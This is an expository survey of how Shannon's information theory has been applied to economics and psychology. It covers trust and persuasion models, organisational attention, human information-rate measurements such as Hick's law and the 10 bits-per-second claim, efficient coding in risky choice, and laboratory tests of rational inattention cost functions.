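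Gossner showed in 2011 that relative entropy also limits how long it takes to earn trust. Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that a new shop will always give honest service. Each day, they buy its expensive product only if they think honest service is at least 80% likely, and everyone learns afterwards how the shop behaved. If customers give honest service a probability of q and the shop then behaves honestly, their surprise is log₂(1/q) bits. If the shop is honest every day, the total surprise cannot exceed log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, because customers gave unbroken honesty at least a 1% chance at the start. Each day that customers distrust the shop too much to buy adds more than 0.32 bits, so there can be at most 20 such days, whatever the shop's real motives.

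The same method works when customers cannot see the shop's behaviour directly. If they see only a daily review that is right 80% of the time, a day of distrust may use up as little as 0.05 bits, so the limit rises to an average of about 128 such days. A shop that cares about the distant future would still find honesty worthwhile, but one that expects to close within a few months might not.

### Persuading a busy audience

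In the guessing game both players want the same thing, whereas Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, study a sender who wants to influence the receiver. The sender could be a firm that has many projects, half of them good, and wants investors to approve as many as possible. Investors gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one, so they approve a project only if they think the probability that it is good is at least 7/8. The firm must commit in advance to a rule for what it will report.

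With unlimited communication, the firm recommends every good project and one-seventh of the bad ones. A recommended project is then good with probability exactly 7/8, and the investors approve 57% of all projects. This takes 0.69 bits per project. Now suppose the firm has time to send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects, or 0.5 bits per project.

| Strategy | Share of projects approved |
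|---|---|
| Present half the projects and ignore the rest | 28.6% |
| Send one message about each pair | 33.3% |
| Use a code covering a very large number of projects | up to 51.9% |
| Unlimited communication | 57.1% |

In the second strategy, the firm recommends both projects in a pair if both are good, does so one time in six if only one is good, and never does so if both are bad. At the limit in the third row, about 10% of rejected projects are good. In every row, investors are just willing to approve what the firm recommends and gain nothing on average, so they are no worse off than with unlimited communication.

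Le Treust and Tomala prove that no strategy can beat the third row's limit, and that a long enough code can come arbitrarily close to it. The usual coding theorem was not enough for the proof, because it assumes a receiver who takes the decoded message at face value. These investors work out what each message implies, given the firm's known strategy, and act in their own interest. With enough projects, only the channel's capacity matters, not whether noise or a shortage of messages limits it.

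The result also gives a reason to use mutual information as a cost. The firm behaves as if it paid a price per bit equal to the value of one more bit. At half a bit per project, an extra hundredth of a bit would raise approvals by about 0.4 percentage points. The price falls to zero at 0.69 bits, whereas λ in rational inattention is fixed and applies to every bit. The gap between the second and third rows shows how much depends on having many projects. A firm with only two projects would get 33.3%, and capacity would be a poor predictor of its results. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies such one-time cases, where the number of available messages matters in its own right.

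### Teams and organisations

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a theory of organisations in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team share one goal but see different facts. The theory concerns what each member should observe, what they should report to each other, and how each should act on what they know. For example, members might report everything to a central office, or only unusual events. In keeping with Marschak's views on entropy, he and Radner value each arrangement by how much it improves the team's results. The theory can also apply to people with different interests if payments give them a shared goal. Nisan and Segal point out that an auctioneer can pay each bidder an amount equal to the gains of all the others, so that every bidder wants the total gain to be as large as possible. Such payments are expensive, but the auctioneer can recover part of the cost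 through entry fees.

Wouter Dessein, Andrea Galeotti and Tano Santos added scarce attention to this kind of model in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (2016). In a simplified example of their argument, four department heads each face local conditions that only they can see, and an operations team has to prepare for whatever they do. The loss rises with the square of the gap between what a head does and what local conditions require. An equal gap between what the head does and what the team prepared for causes a loss 16 times as large. The team can take in 6 bits in total. Ignoring local conditions would cause a loss of 1 unit per department.

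| Departments the team follows | Bits for each | How far their heads respond to local conditions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99.6% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 80% | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 2.44 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 33% | 2.67 |

The team does best to follow two departments closely and ignore the other two, whose heads then respond to only 6% of any change and mostly stick to a routine. A head whom the team follows closely is freer to adapt, and the more a head adapts, the more the team gains by paying attention. If the team could take in 12 bits, it would do best to follow all four departments equally, with a total loss of 0.8. Dessein and colleagues conclude that organisations with little attention available should concentrate it on a few leaders or core activities.

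Routine is also central to an earlier paper by Dessein and Santos, *Adaptive Organizations* (2006). Employees with narrow, specialised jobs must coordinate with many colleagues, so a highly specialised firm may do best to fix a plan and ignore what its employees learn locally. Better communication can reduce specialisation, because it makes adapting to local information worthwhile, and adapting is easier when each person handles several related tasks.

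The advice to focus in the four-department example depends on measuring attention in bits, because each bit removes three-quarters of the remaining variance. If each unit of attention added the same amount of precision, as each observation does for a surveyor, the operations team would do best to follow all four departments equally, however little attention it had.

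## Measurements of human information capacity

Models of rational inattention represent people as channels with limited capacity. Psychologists began trying to measure that capacity within a few years of Shannon's paper, long before economists used the results.

### Reaction times and absolute judgements

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick asked people to press a matching key as soon as a lamp lit up. He used between two and ten lamps, which flashed in random order. Reaction time rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four cost about as much extra time as going from four to eight. A year later Ray Hyman plotted reaction times against bits and found a straight line,

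T = a + b·H

where H is the entropy of the next flash. Average reaction time rose whether Hyman raised the entropy by adding lamps or by making their probabilities more even, which made the bit look like a natural unit for thought. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of seventy years of such measurements, give the rate in these experiments as about 5 bits a second. Each extra bit therefore took about a fifth of a second.

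Paul Fitts applied information theory to movement in 1954. Hitting a small, distant target is like picking one of many possible positions, so it carries more bits than hitting a large target close by. Fitts's practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits a second in short bursts. Engineers still test pointing devices this way. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people using an ordinary mouse achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second.

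George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven" dealt mainly with amounts of information rather than rates. In an absolute judgement experiment, a listener learns a number for each of several tones of different pitch, then hears one tone at a time and tries to give its number. People rarely confuse two or three tones. As the set grows they make more mistakes, and the mutual information between tone and answer levels off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. Miller's figure was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water, and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line.

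Donald Laming's critique of this research, *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010), includes a full set of results for ten levels of loudness, 2 decibels apart. Of 1,720 answers, 52% were correct. Perfect identification would have carried 3.3 bits, but the mutual information was 1.65 bits, equivalent to telling three levels apart without error.

Miller also gave a rate, which Marschak quoted in the Ely Lecture: a skilled typist or pianist can transmit 25 bits a second, which is probably near the upper limit. Marschak put the average person at 10 bits or less, but he explained this as an inability to identify one item among more than about a thousand, which is an amount of information rather than a rate.

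Short-term memory holds a roughly constant number of familiar units, which Miller called chunks, rather than a fixed number of bits. Miller noted that people can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. An isolated English word carries about 10 bits, so a memory limited to 23 bits would hold two or three words, but people can repeat about five. Because the limit is on chunks, a person who learns to group binary digits into larger units can remember more bits without holding more chunks.

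### Why psychologists lost interest

Psychologists mostly stopped using information theory within a couple of decades. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, a 2020 workshop abstract, attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring how uncertain people feel and of relating uncertainty to how much they care about the outcome. The second difficulty resembles Marschak's complaint about payoffs.

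The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who had attended seminars on information theory at MIT during the boom, gave a more basic reason in 2003. Shannon's theory treats messages as interchangeable labels, while the things people see and hear resemble one another to different degrees. Laming's loudness results make the problem easy to see. When listeners were wrong, they chose the level directly above or below the right one 85% of the time. Suppose someone shuffled the names of the answers, so that people who heard the quietest tone usually called it the eighth loudest. The mutual information would still be exactly 1.65 bits, because the answers would reveal just as much about the tones to anyone who knew the new names. A measure that cannot distinguish sensible mistakes from absurd ones is of limited use to a psychologist. (Economists later met the same problem with states that look alike.)

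Laming wrote a book in 1968 that explained reaction times with information theory, but he later decided that the idea did not work. Hick's law follows from Shannon's theory only if people operate near their capacity. That requires long coded messages, but Hick's subjects answered one flash at a time. They would also have been bad at storing several flashes before answering. Laming gives results for students who had to respond to an item from one, two or three steps earlier. Their accuracy was 99% at one step, 93% at two and 70% at three.

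The law also fails in some experiments. In 1959 J. A. Leonard replaced the lamps with keys that vibrated under people's fingers, and reaction times hardly changed between two keys and eight. People had only to move the finger that felt the vibration, which takes almost no translation from signal to response, so Hick's subjects probably spent much of their reaction time working out which key went with which lamp. This suggests that the cost of a bit in economic models can depend on how information reaches people.

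### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, revived the subject by claiming that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. They collected existing results from laboratories, typing studies, memory contests and computer games, and converted them all to bits per second.

An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute types 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that, by Shannon's estimate, each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits a second. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the rate would be almost 48 bits a second. The lower figure is the right one because typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when the letters are random. Small differences in how hard or how long the typist presses a key are not counted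 as information, since they do not change the text.

| Activity | What the person does | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | Recalls 1,467 digits after five minutes' study | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | Takes in one of 2⁶⁵ positions in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | Takes in one of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
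| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |

Several of these rates come from world champions, so they describe peak rather than typical human performance. The Rubik's Cube is useful because the solver looks first and moves afterwards. Champions spend about equal time on the two stages, which suggests that finger speed is not what limits them.

The senses take in far more information than people express in behaviour. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister multiply this by 6 million cones to get 1.6 billion bits a second for one eye. The ratio of sensory input to behaviour is then about 100 million to one. They find no convincing explanation for this ratio. Noise in nerve cells does not explain it, since a single cell in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second by itself. They think a large part of the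 answer is that the senses process many things in parallel while people think about one thing at a time, but it is unknown why thinking is serial.

The ratio compares two different kinds of quantity. The figure for the eye is a capacity that includes every detail the cones could signal, useful or not, while the figure for behaviour counts only differences that matter to a chosen task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes precise control of grip, muscles and joints, but this control adds nothing to the count because it all serves a single choice. Jiang also notes that the estimates all come from observed behaviour, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings remains possible.

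Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on what is counted. Zheng and Meister's table gives 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and 13 for listening to English. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites almost the same numbers, 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Both figures are valid because many of the sounds are predictable once a listener knows the words. Much of what someone says is also predictable from the conversation, so a count that excluded this predictable content would be lower still.

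Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate far higher. For conscious tasks he found the argument "pretty airtight". Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, reports Meister's reply that fast unconscious learning is possible in principle but that he has seen no evidence for it. This reply addresses unconscious learning more than Sauerbrei's point about balance. Leaving out unconscious processing matters little for economics, because reading a price or a contract is a conscious task.

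The figure of 10 is best read as an order of magnitude, with most careful estimates between 5 and 50. That is enough to show that people can absorb only a tiny part of the data around them.

### Precision where it is most often needed

Neuroscientists had meanwhile applied Shannon's theory in a way that does not require measuring a total information rate. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018) starts from the fact that the brain has a finite number of nerve cells, each with a maximum firing rate. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, a nervous system with such limits adapts to its surroundings and represents common stimuli more precisely than rare ones.

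Suppose a shopper can distinguish only six levels of price. Two-thirds of the prices in the shop lie between $4 and $8, one-sixth lie below $4, and one-sixth lie between $8 and $12. Six levels, each $2 wide, would carry 2.25 bits about each price. The shopper gets the most information, 2.58 bits, by using four $1 levels between $4 and $8, one level below $4, and one above $8. The shopper can then tell $4.50 from $5.50, but not $9 from $11.

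The best code for carrying bits need not be the best for making decisions. In this example, the code that carries the most bits gives the common range four times as many levels per dollar as the rest. A code that minimised the average squared error would use a ratio of only about 1.6, if the shopper had many levels to allocate. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues therefore judge a code by the payoff it yields in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017). They studied cells in monkeys' brains whose firing depends on the value of an offered good. These cells adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same change in value affects firing more when the range is narrow. But their response stays close to a straight line even where a curve would be better, so the adaptation is useful but not fully efficient.

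Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford used noisy perception to explain why people turn down small gambles with favourable odds, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021). Expected utility theory has trouble explaining this behaviour. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, under the theory, a person who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. In the 2021 experiment, subjects chose repeatedly between a sure amount C and a 58% chance of a larger amount X. Their choices varied when the same question was repeated, and depended mainly on the ratio of X to C.

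In Khaw, Li and Woodford's model, people have no dislike of risk. They have a noisy impression of each sum, on a logarithmic scale, and sensibly correct for the noise by moving their estimate towards the sums they usually see. If β is the weight they give to the impression, they are equally likely to choose either option when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

where p is the probability of winning. With a sure $10 on offer and perfect perception, β is 1 and the prize has to be $17.24. If β is 0.8, the prize has to be $19.76, because both sums seem closer to the usual amount than they are and the gap between them seems smaller. An economist who ignored the noise would conclude that this person is risk-averse.

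The result depends on the assumption that people expect sure amounts and prizes to be about the same size. Someone who had learned that prizes are usually 1.72 times as large as the sure amounts would correct the two estimates towards different values, and the bias would vanish. So the theory predicts that a person's apparent taste for risk will change with the sums they are used to, which an experimenter can control.

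Frydman and Jin (2022), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, ran two preregistered experiments that varied how often subjects saw payoffs of different sizes. In the first, people's willingness to take a gamble responded more strongly to payoffs they saw more often. The same people were also quicker and more accurate at judging which of two numbers was larger when they had seen those numbers often. A change in attitudes to risk could not explain this improvement, because comparing two numbers involves no risk. In the second experiment, making large payoffs more common led people to take more risk. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, a working paper they revised in April 2025, extend the approach to probabilities and report that people's valuations of lotteries respond more to probabilities they expect to meet often.

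In *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023) re-examine the data and stress that subjects were not told how the payoffs were distributed. Subjects could only learn the distribution during the experiment. If efficient coding causes the differences, they should therefore grow over the course of the experiment, which averages over a whole session cannot show. A difference already present in the first few choices would need another explanation.

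In a 2023 brain-imaging study, Miguel Barretto-García and colleagues, including Woodford, reported that people whose brains represented numbers less precisely were more averse to risk. This correlation across individuals is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that changes what people see, but the researchers measured the noise in these representations separately from the choices it is supposed to explain.

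Rafael Polanía, Woodford and Christian Ruff applied efficient coding to tastes in *Efficient coding of subjective value* (2019). People rated foods more than once and also chose between them. A single model, in which people represent values efficiently given the values they usually encounter, explained both the variation in their ratings and the occasional inconsistency of their choices. An experimenter knows the brightness of a light but, as *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (2021) points out, has only limited access to a snack's true value to a person, so the evidence for tastes is less direct than the evidence for numbers and money.

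It is also unclear how completely people adapt. In *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (2020), participants judged which of two groups contained more items. They adapted to the quantities they were shown, but in the way the theory predicts for people who must also limit how much they learn about which quantities are common. Perfect adaptation would require detailed knowledge of the environment, which is also costly to acquire.

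### What a rate leaves open

Efficient coding and rational inattention both describe the best use of a limited capacity, but they can predict different mistakes. In Sims's model, people choose what to learn for each decision, so they can look closely at something rare if the stakes are high. In Woodford's *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice* (2012), perceptions are as accurate as possible on average for the environment to which people have adapted, so a person may perceive an unusual value poorly even when the stakes are high. Woodford's *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice* (2014) found that a model with an efficient but more restricted process of choice fitted data on choices and reaction times better than standard rational inattention did. The laboratory evidence supports the idea that people use limited capacity well, but casts some doubt on the complete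 flexibility that Sims assumed.

The measured rates are much less useful for explaining why prices and wages adjust slowly. At 10 bits a second, a manager who works eight hours a day could process about 19 million bits in a quarter. The firm that closed 25% of the gap between its price and the ideal price each quarter took in only 0.21 bits per quarter about the ideal price, which a manager could process in about a fiftieth of a second. A limit on total capacity therefore cannot by itself make such a firm adjust slowly, as Sims conceded.

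The two kinds of bit are also not directly comparable. A page of accounts with 3,000 characters takes about five minutes to read at the typist's rate, and may reveal only a small fraction of a bit about the best price. An economist using the standard theory would count only that fraction towards the manager's information cost, while a psychologist would count all 3,000 bits. To work out how much attention the manager should give to prices, an economist needs to know how much reading it takes to learn something useful, and what else the manager could do with those five minutes.

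## Choice experiments that test the cost of information

To measure the cost of attention, economists need to know what people have learned. They infer this from choices, because people may not be able to report it. In the basic experiment, a screen shows 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 are red, and subjects know that the two numbers are equally likely. One button earns a prize if 49 are red, and the other if 51 are. There is no time limit, so subjects could get every answer right by counting, but few bother to count. Dean reports a typical accuracy of about 70% in *Rational Inattention in Economic Choice*.

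After many rounds, the experimenter has state-dependent choice data, which record how often a subject chose each action in each state. Suppose a subject presses "49" in 80% of the rounds with 49 red balls and in 40% of the rounds with 51. When the subject presses "49", the chance of being right is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, and the experimenter treats this as the subject's posterior belief when making that choice. The subject may have known more, because two different signals could have led to the same button, so the choices give a lower limit on what the subject learned.

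### Choices that some cost could explain

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) sets out two conditions that such data must meet to be consistent with rational inattention under some cost of information. One is that people use what they know: in the rounds where they choose a given action, no other action would pay more on average. Someone who mostly presses "49" when there are 51 red balls fails this condition, because swapping the buttons would earn more.

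The other condition is that people use their information where it pays most. Dean gives an example that fails this condition, in which a subject is right 75% of the time when a correct answer pays 10 and 67% of the time when it pays 20. The table shows what each level of accuracy would earn at each prize.

| Prize | With 75% accuracy | With 67% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.50 | 6.67 |
| 20 | 15.00 | 13.33 |

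The subject earns 7.50 + 13.33 = 20.83. Using the better information for the larger prize would earn 15.00 + 6.67 = 21.67. The total cost of information would be the same, because the subject would acquire the same two signals either way. So no cost of information, Shannon's or any other, can make the original choices optimal. In a simple guessing task like this, the condition requires only that accuracy never falls as the prize rises.

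Data that meet both conditions also reveal something about the cost. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, compare a subject to a competitive firm. A firm increases production until one more unit costs as much as it sells for, and a subject increases attention until one more percentage point of accuracy costs as much as it earns. Measuring accuracy at many prize levels therefore traces out the marginal cost of accuracy, just as a supply curve shows a firm's marginal cost.

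### Higher stakes and extra options

The most thorough tests are in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018), a manuscript that reports four experiments with balls on a screen. The published version (Dean and Neligh, 2023) has the same main conclusions.

In the experiment on stakes, 52 students each played 50 rounds at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning $40. Experimenters often pay in chances instead of cash because, under expected utility theory, the value of a chance is proportional to its probability, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Subjects had to stay until everyone was done, so finishing early saved them little time.

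Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest prize to 75% at the highest. Of the subjects, 81% showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. This test is lenient because 50 rounds at each prize can reveal only large violations. But the rise in average accuracy is evidence against models in which people have a signal of fixed quality, including Sims's original model with a fixed capacity for the task.

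In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general test. If the set of things a person can learn is fixed, the pattern of learning they use at one prize cannot be better than the pattern they use at another. In guessing tasks with equally likely states, accuracy must therefore be the same at every prize. They applied the test to data from three earlier studies, including an equations task from Dean and Neligh's published paper.

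| Task | Accuracy at lowest stakes | Accuracy at highest stakes | Fixed capacity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 of 100 balls red? | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 83% | 84% | No |
| Does a group of shapes contain more heptagons or nonagons? | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Is an angle 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees? | 45% | 44% | No |

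The contrast between the last two tasks is the most informative, because the same 81 people did both for the same range of prizes. Dots can be counted, so effort improves the answer, but a person judging an angle by eye soon gains little from looking longer. A fixed capacity may therefore be a good model of judgements at a glance and a poor one of tasks in which people can work harder. Because the test covers only the attention people give to one task, it cannot rule out a fixed total that they divide between the experiment and their own thoughts.

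Dean and Neligh also tested the prediction that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Subjects could take a safe option worth 50 points or a second option that paid slightly more than 50 if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were. Subjects had little reason to find out the number of red balls, and when it was 51, they took the second option 28% of the time. The experimenters then added a third option, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. This gave subjects more reason to find out the number, and when 51 balls were red, they now took the second option 56% of the time.

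Models in which people have random tastes, or a signal of fixed quality, cannot produce this increase. Only 28 people took part, seven for each of four versions of the payoffs. The increase appeared in all four versions but was significant at the 5% level in only one or two, so the evidence depends mainly on the pooled data. Individually, 39% of the subjects showed a significant increase.

### The exact response to stakes

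These results support rational inattention in general. Shannon's cost makes much sharper predictions. With two equally likely states and a prize x for a correct guess, the logit rule implies that accuracy p satisfies

ln[p/(1 − p)] = x/λ

so accuracy at a single prize determines λ, and λ determines accuracy at every other prize. The 67% accuracy at 5 points implies that λ is about 7 points per nat, and accuracy at 40 points should then be over 99%. It was 71%. The 75% accuracy at 95 points implies a λ of about 85, twelve times as high.

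The table compares the observed accuracies with those implied by two of Dean and Neligh's estimated cost functions. In one, λ is constant at about $29 per nat. In the other, cost is proportional to mutual information raised to the power 4.23, so doubling the information multiplies the cost by 19.

| Points for a correct answer | Observed accuracy | Constant λ | Cost rising with a power of the bits |
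|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 52% | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 64% | 72% |
| 70 | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| 95 | 75% | 79% | 74% |

Average accuracy can barely change with the prize even if everyone follows Shannon's formula. This happens if some people have a very low λ and are nearly always right, while others have a very high λ and guess at most prizes. Dean and Neligh therefore also looked at individuals. In 221 comparisons of one subject's accuracy at two prizes, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 cases and significantly faster in only 8.

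Paying subjects in chances of winning a prize may also have contributed to the discrepancy. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, contrary to expected utility theory. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 95% chance of a prize feels only six times as good as a 5% chance, rather than 19 times. With this correction, the λ implied by the subjects' accuracy still rises almost fourfold between the lowest and highest prizes. This weighting could therefore explain much of the discrepancy, but probably not all.

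In the dot-counting task, where stakes mattered most, accuracy also rose less with stakes than Shannon's formula predicts. If λ is set to match the 48% accuracy at the lowest stakes, the formula implies almost perfect accuracy at the highest stakes, but subjects were right 71% of the time.

### Changing the prior

With Shannon's cost, as in the two-state guess, people should stay equally sure of their choices when the prior changes. Once the prior alone makes them surer than that, they should stop gathering information. The same prediction follows from every uniformly posterior-separable cost, so confirming it would not show that Shannon's is the right one.

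In an experiment with 54 people, Dean and Neligh tested whether each person's choices at even odds predict if that person stops examining a display when the odds are uneven. Each display had 47 or 53 red balls, and the prize was $10. The prior probability of 47 red balls was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%.

| Prior | Chose only the likelier state, among people predicted to stop looking | Chose only the likelier state, among people predicted to keep looking |
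|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 3% |
| 75% | 46% | 10% |
| 85% | 41% | 14% |

The table includes only people whose posteriors at even odds were significantly above or below the new prior. The direction of the results matches the prediction, but most of the people predicted to stop looking did not. Those who kept looking, as predicted, mostly held the same posteriors as before, and only one of six comparisons showed a difference even at the 10% level. But the comparisons at the two highest priors involved ten and eight people, so they could easily have missed moderate changes.

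Subjects took the prior into account, choosing 47 more often in both states as its probability rose. They came closest to misusing their information at the 85% prior. Those who bet on the unlikely state were right only about half the time, so on average they gained nothing over betting on the likely state.

### Similar states and rare places

Shannon's cost fails most clearly when states resemble one another. In Dean and Neligh's last experiment, 23 people judged whether more than 50 of 100 balls were red. The number of red balls had between 8 and 20 possible values, all equally likely, and a correct answer always paid $10. Shannon's formula implies equal accuracy whatever the number, but accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50.

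A much older experiment raises a similar problem, even though its states don't look alike. In 1977, the psychologists Shaw and Shaw reported an experiment in which people had to identify a letter that flashed briefly at one of eight positions around a circle. When the letter appeared at some positions more often than at others, people identified it more accurately at the common ones. Michael Woodford pointed out in his 2012 paper on inattentive valuation that Shannon's cost predicts equal accuracy at every position. Accuracy at a rare position adds little to expected reward, but this is offset by how little it adds to mutual information, because both are averages weighted by how often each position occurs.

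Woodford instead limits the capacity of the perceptual channel itself, which does not depend on how often each position occurs. Preparing to read a letter at a rare position then uses as much capacity as preparing to read one at a common position, so people do better to prepare for the common positions. This fits both the result and the idea that people must decide where to direct their attention before the letter appears, whereas under the unrestricted theory they can choose any relation between the letter, its position and their answer.

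### Rival cost functions on the same data

Several of the rival cost functions were designed to fix one of these failures. *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) reports how well four of them fit the combined data from the experiments on stakes and on similar states. The fit is scored by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better.

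| Cost function | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's cost | 1 | 1,681 |
| Neighbourhoods, so that similar states are harder to tell apart | 2 | 722 |
| Neighbourhoods, with mutual information raised to a power | 3 | 423 |
| Neighbourhoods, with a more general form of entropy | 3 | 397 |

The improvements are far too large to be explained by the extra parameters alone. Both changes to Shannon's cost help. Neighbourhoods allow accuracy to fall near the threshold of 50, and a power or a more general entropy allows accuracy to rise slowly with the prize.

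The estimates are less stable than one would expect from the scores. The best-fitting power of mutual information is 4.23 for the experiment on stakes, 0.94 for the experiment on similar states, and 1.99 for the two combined. The estimate of 0.94 is close to Shannon's value of 1, but that experiment had only one prize, so it provides little evidence about how costs rise. An economist predicting behaviour in a new setting would not know which power to use.

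The cost function that best described behaviour also varied from person to person. In the experiment on stakes, Shannon's cost best described 29% of subjects, one of the two more flexible costs best described 42%, and the remaining 29% apparently gave the task no attention. In the experiment on similar states, a cost with neighbourhoods best described 73%.

Dean's comparison does not include the log-likelihood-ratio cost of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, which is proportional to the amount of evidence a person gathers. This cost handles similar states well, but it would have trouble explaining the response to stakes. For two equally likely states, accuracies of 67% at 5 points and 75% at 95 points imply that the cost per unit of evidence was eleven times as high at the larger prize, almost the same discrepancy as with Shannon's cost. Allowing for the similarity of states therefore does not explain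 why people respond so little to the size of the prize.

### Do people waste the information they use?

*A Study on Information-Efficient Inference in Human Decision-Making* (Li, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether a person can use few bits of information and still use them well. It used the information bottleneck, a method related to rate-distortion theory, to compare the mutual information between the evidence and a person's answers with the mutual information between those answers and the truth. The first quantity limits how large the second can be.

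Online participants saw five shapes at a time and had to say which of two racehorses the shapes came from. In the basic version, a strong shape made one horse about three times as likely as the other, and a weak shape made it 1.6 times as likely. Participants can come close to the limit if they make most of their mistakes when the shapes are evenly balanced. They fall short if they sometimes ignore clear evidence or give weak shapes too much weight, because their answers then depend on the evidence in ways that do not help predict the horse.

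People varied widely in how much information they used, but 53 of 60 participants in the basic version were statistically indistinguishable from the limit. People used more information and predicted better when they saw the shapes for 1.75 seconds instead of 0.75, and when they were offered a small payment for accuracy. In one of Li's analyses, however, the effect of payment on prediction just missed significance. Neither change significantly affected how close people came to the limit.

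A harder version made the strong shapes worth far more than the weak ones, with ratios of about 14 and 1.5. Of 30 participants, 15 still performed close to the limit, but 11 performed as if they treated strong and weak shapes as equal. Participants may therefore have been efficient in the basic version partly because simple rules of thumb come close to the best strategy in that task.

Li's results suggest that people often make good use of the bits they take in. The results do not show that effort is proportional to the number of bits, because people would want to avoid wasting information under almost any information cost.

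Rational inattention also assumes that people know what their attention costs. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* by offering people help that makes attention easier, such as a simpler version of a task, and asking what they would pay for it. If the help raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, raising the prize by $10 should make the help worth about $2 more. Subjects offered more when the prize was larger, but the increase was too small, and practice and feedback did not always correct the mistake.

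*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) uses millions of online chess moves to test rational inattention outside the laboratory and without a perceptual task. Thinking longer improves the current move but leaves less time for later ones. Strong players balanced the two at the margin, whereas weak players spent too long on their moves. Having less time also led players away from the best allocation. This agrees with the view that people learn good attention strategies through experience, but the test concerns time and does not depend on Shannon's measure.

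### Is the display to blame?

Defenders of Shannon's cost can reply that the ball experiments violate the theory's assumption that people can choose information in any form, because a screen of balls offers only one. Suppose a subject could learn the number of red balls only by looking at balls one at a time. To be right three-quarters of the time about whether 49 or 51 were red, the subject would have to look at more than 90 of the 100 balls. If the possible numbers were 10 and 90, one ball would give 90% accuracy. The difficulty of telling similar states apart would then come from the display, and a constant cost per bit might still describe the effort of reading the answer in a newspaper.

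Dean and Neligh suggest studying a model in which people learn separately about the colour of each ball, but counting alone cannot explain their data. The last few balls make the greatest difference to accuracy, so someone who could learn only by counting would do best to count nearly all of them or hardly any. Yet in the experiment with 47 or 53 red balls, 24 of the 54 subjects were between 60% and 85% sure at even odds. These subjects probably formed a rough impression of the whole screen, and a model of that impression would need its own assumptions about visual perception.

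Critics answer that most real settings restrict information too. A shop's accounts list sales and wages, not the best price. A house buyer sees the rooms and a survey, and an employer sees what applicants put in their CVs. If Shannon's cost holds only where people can get an answer to any question in any degree of detail, economists who use it should show that their firms and households can do so. People with a newspaper or a search engine are closer to that position than a shop owner with only accounts, so the defence may be sound for only some applications.

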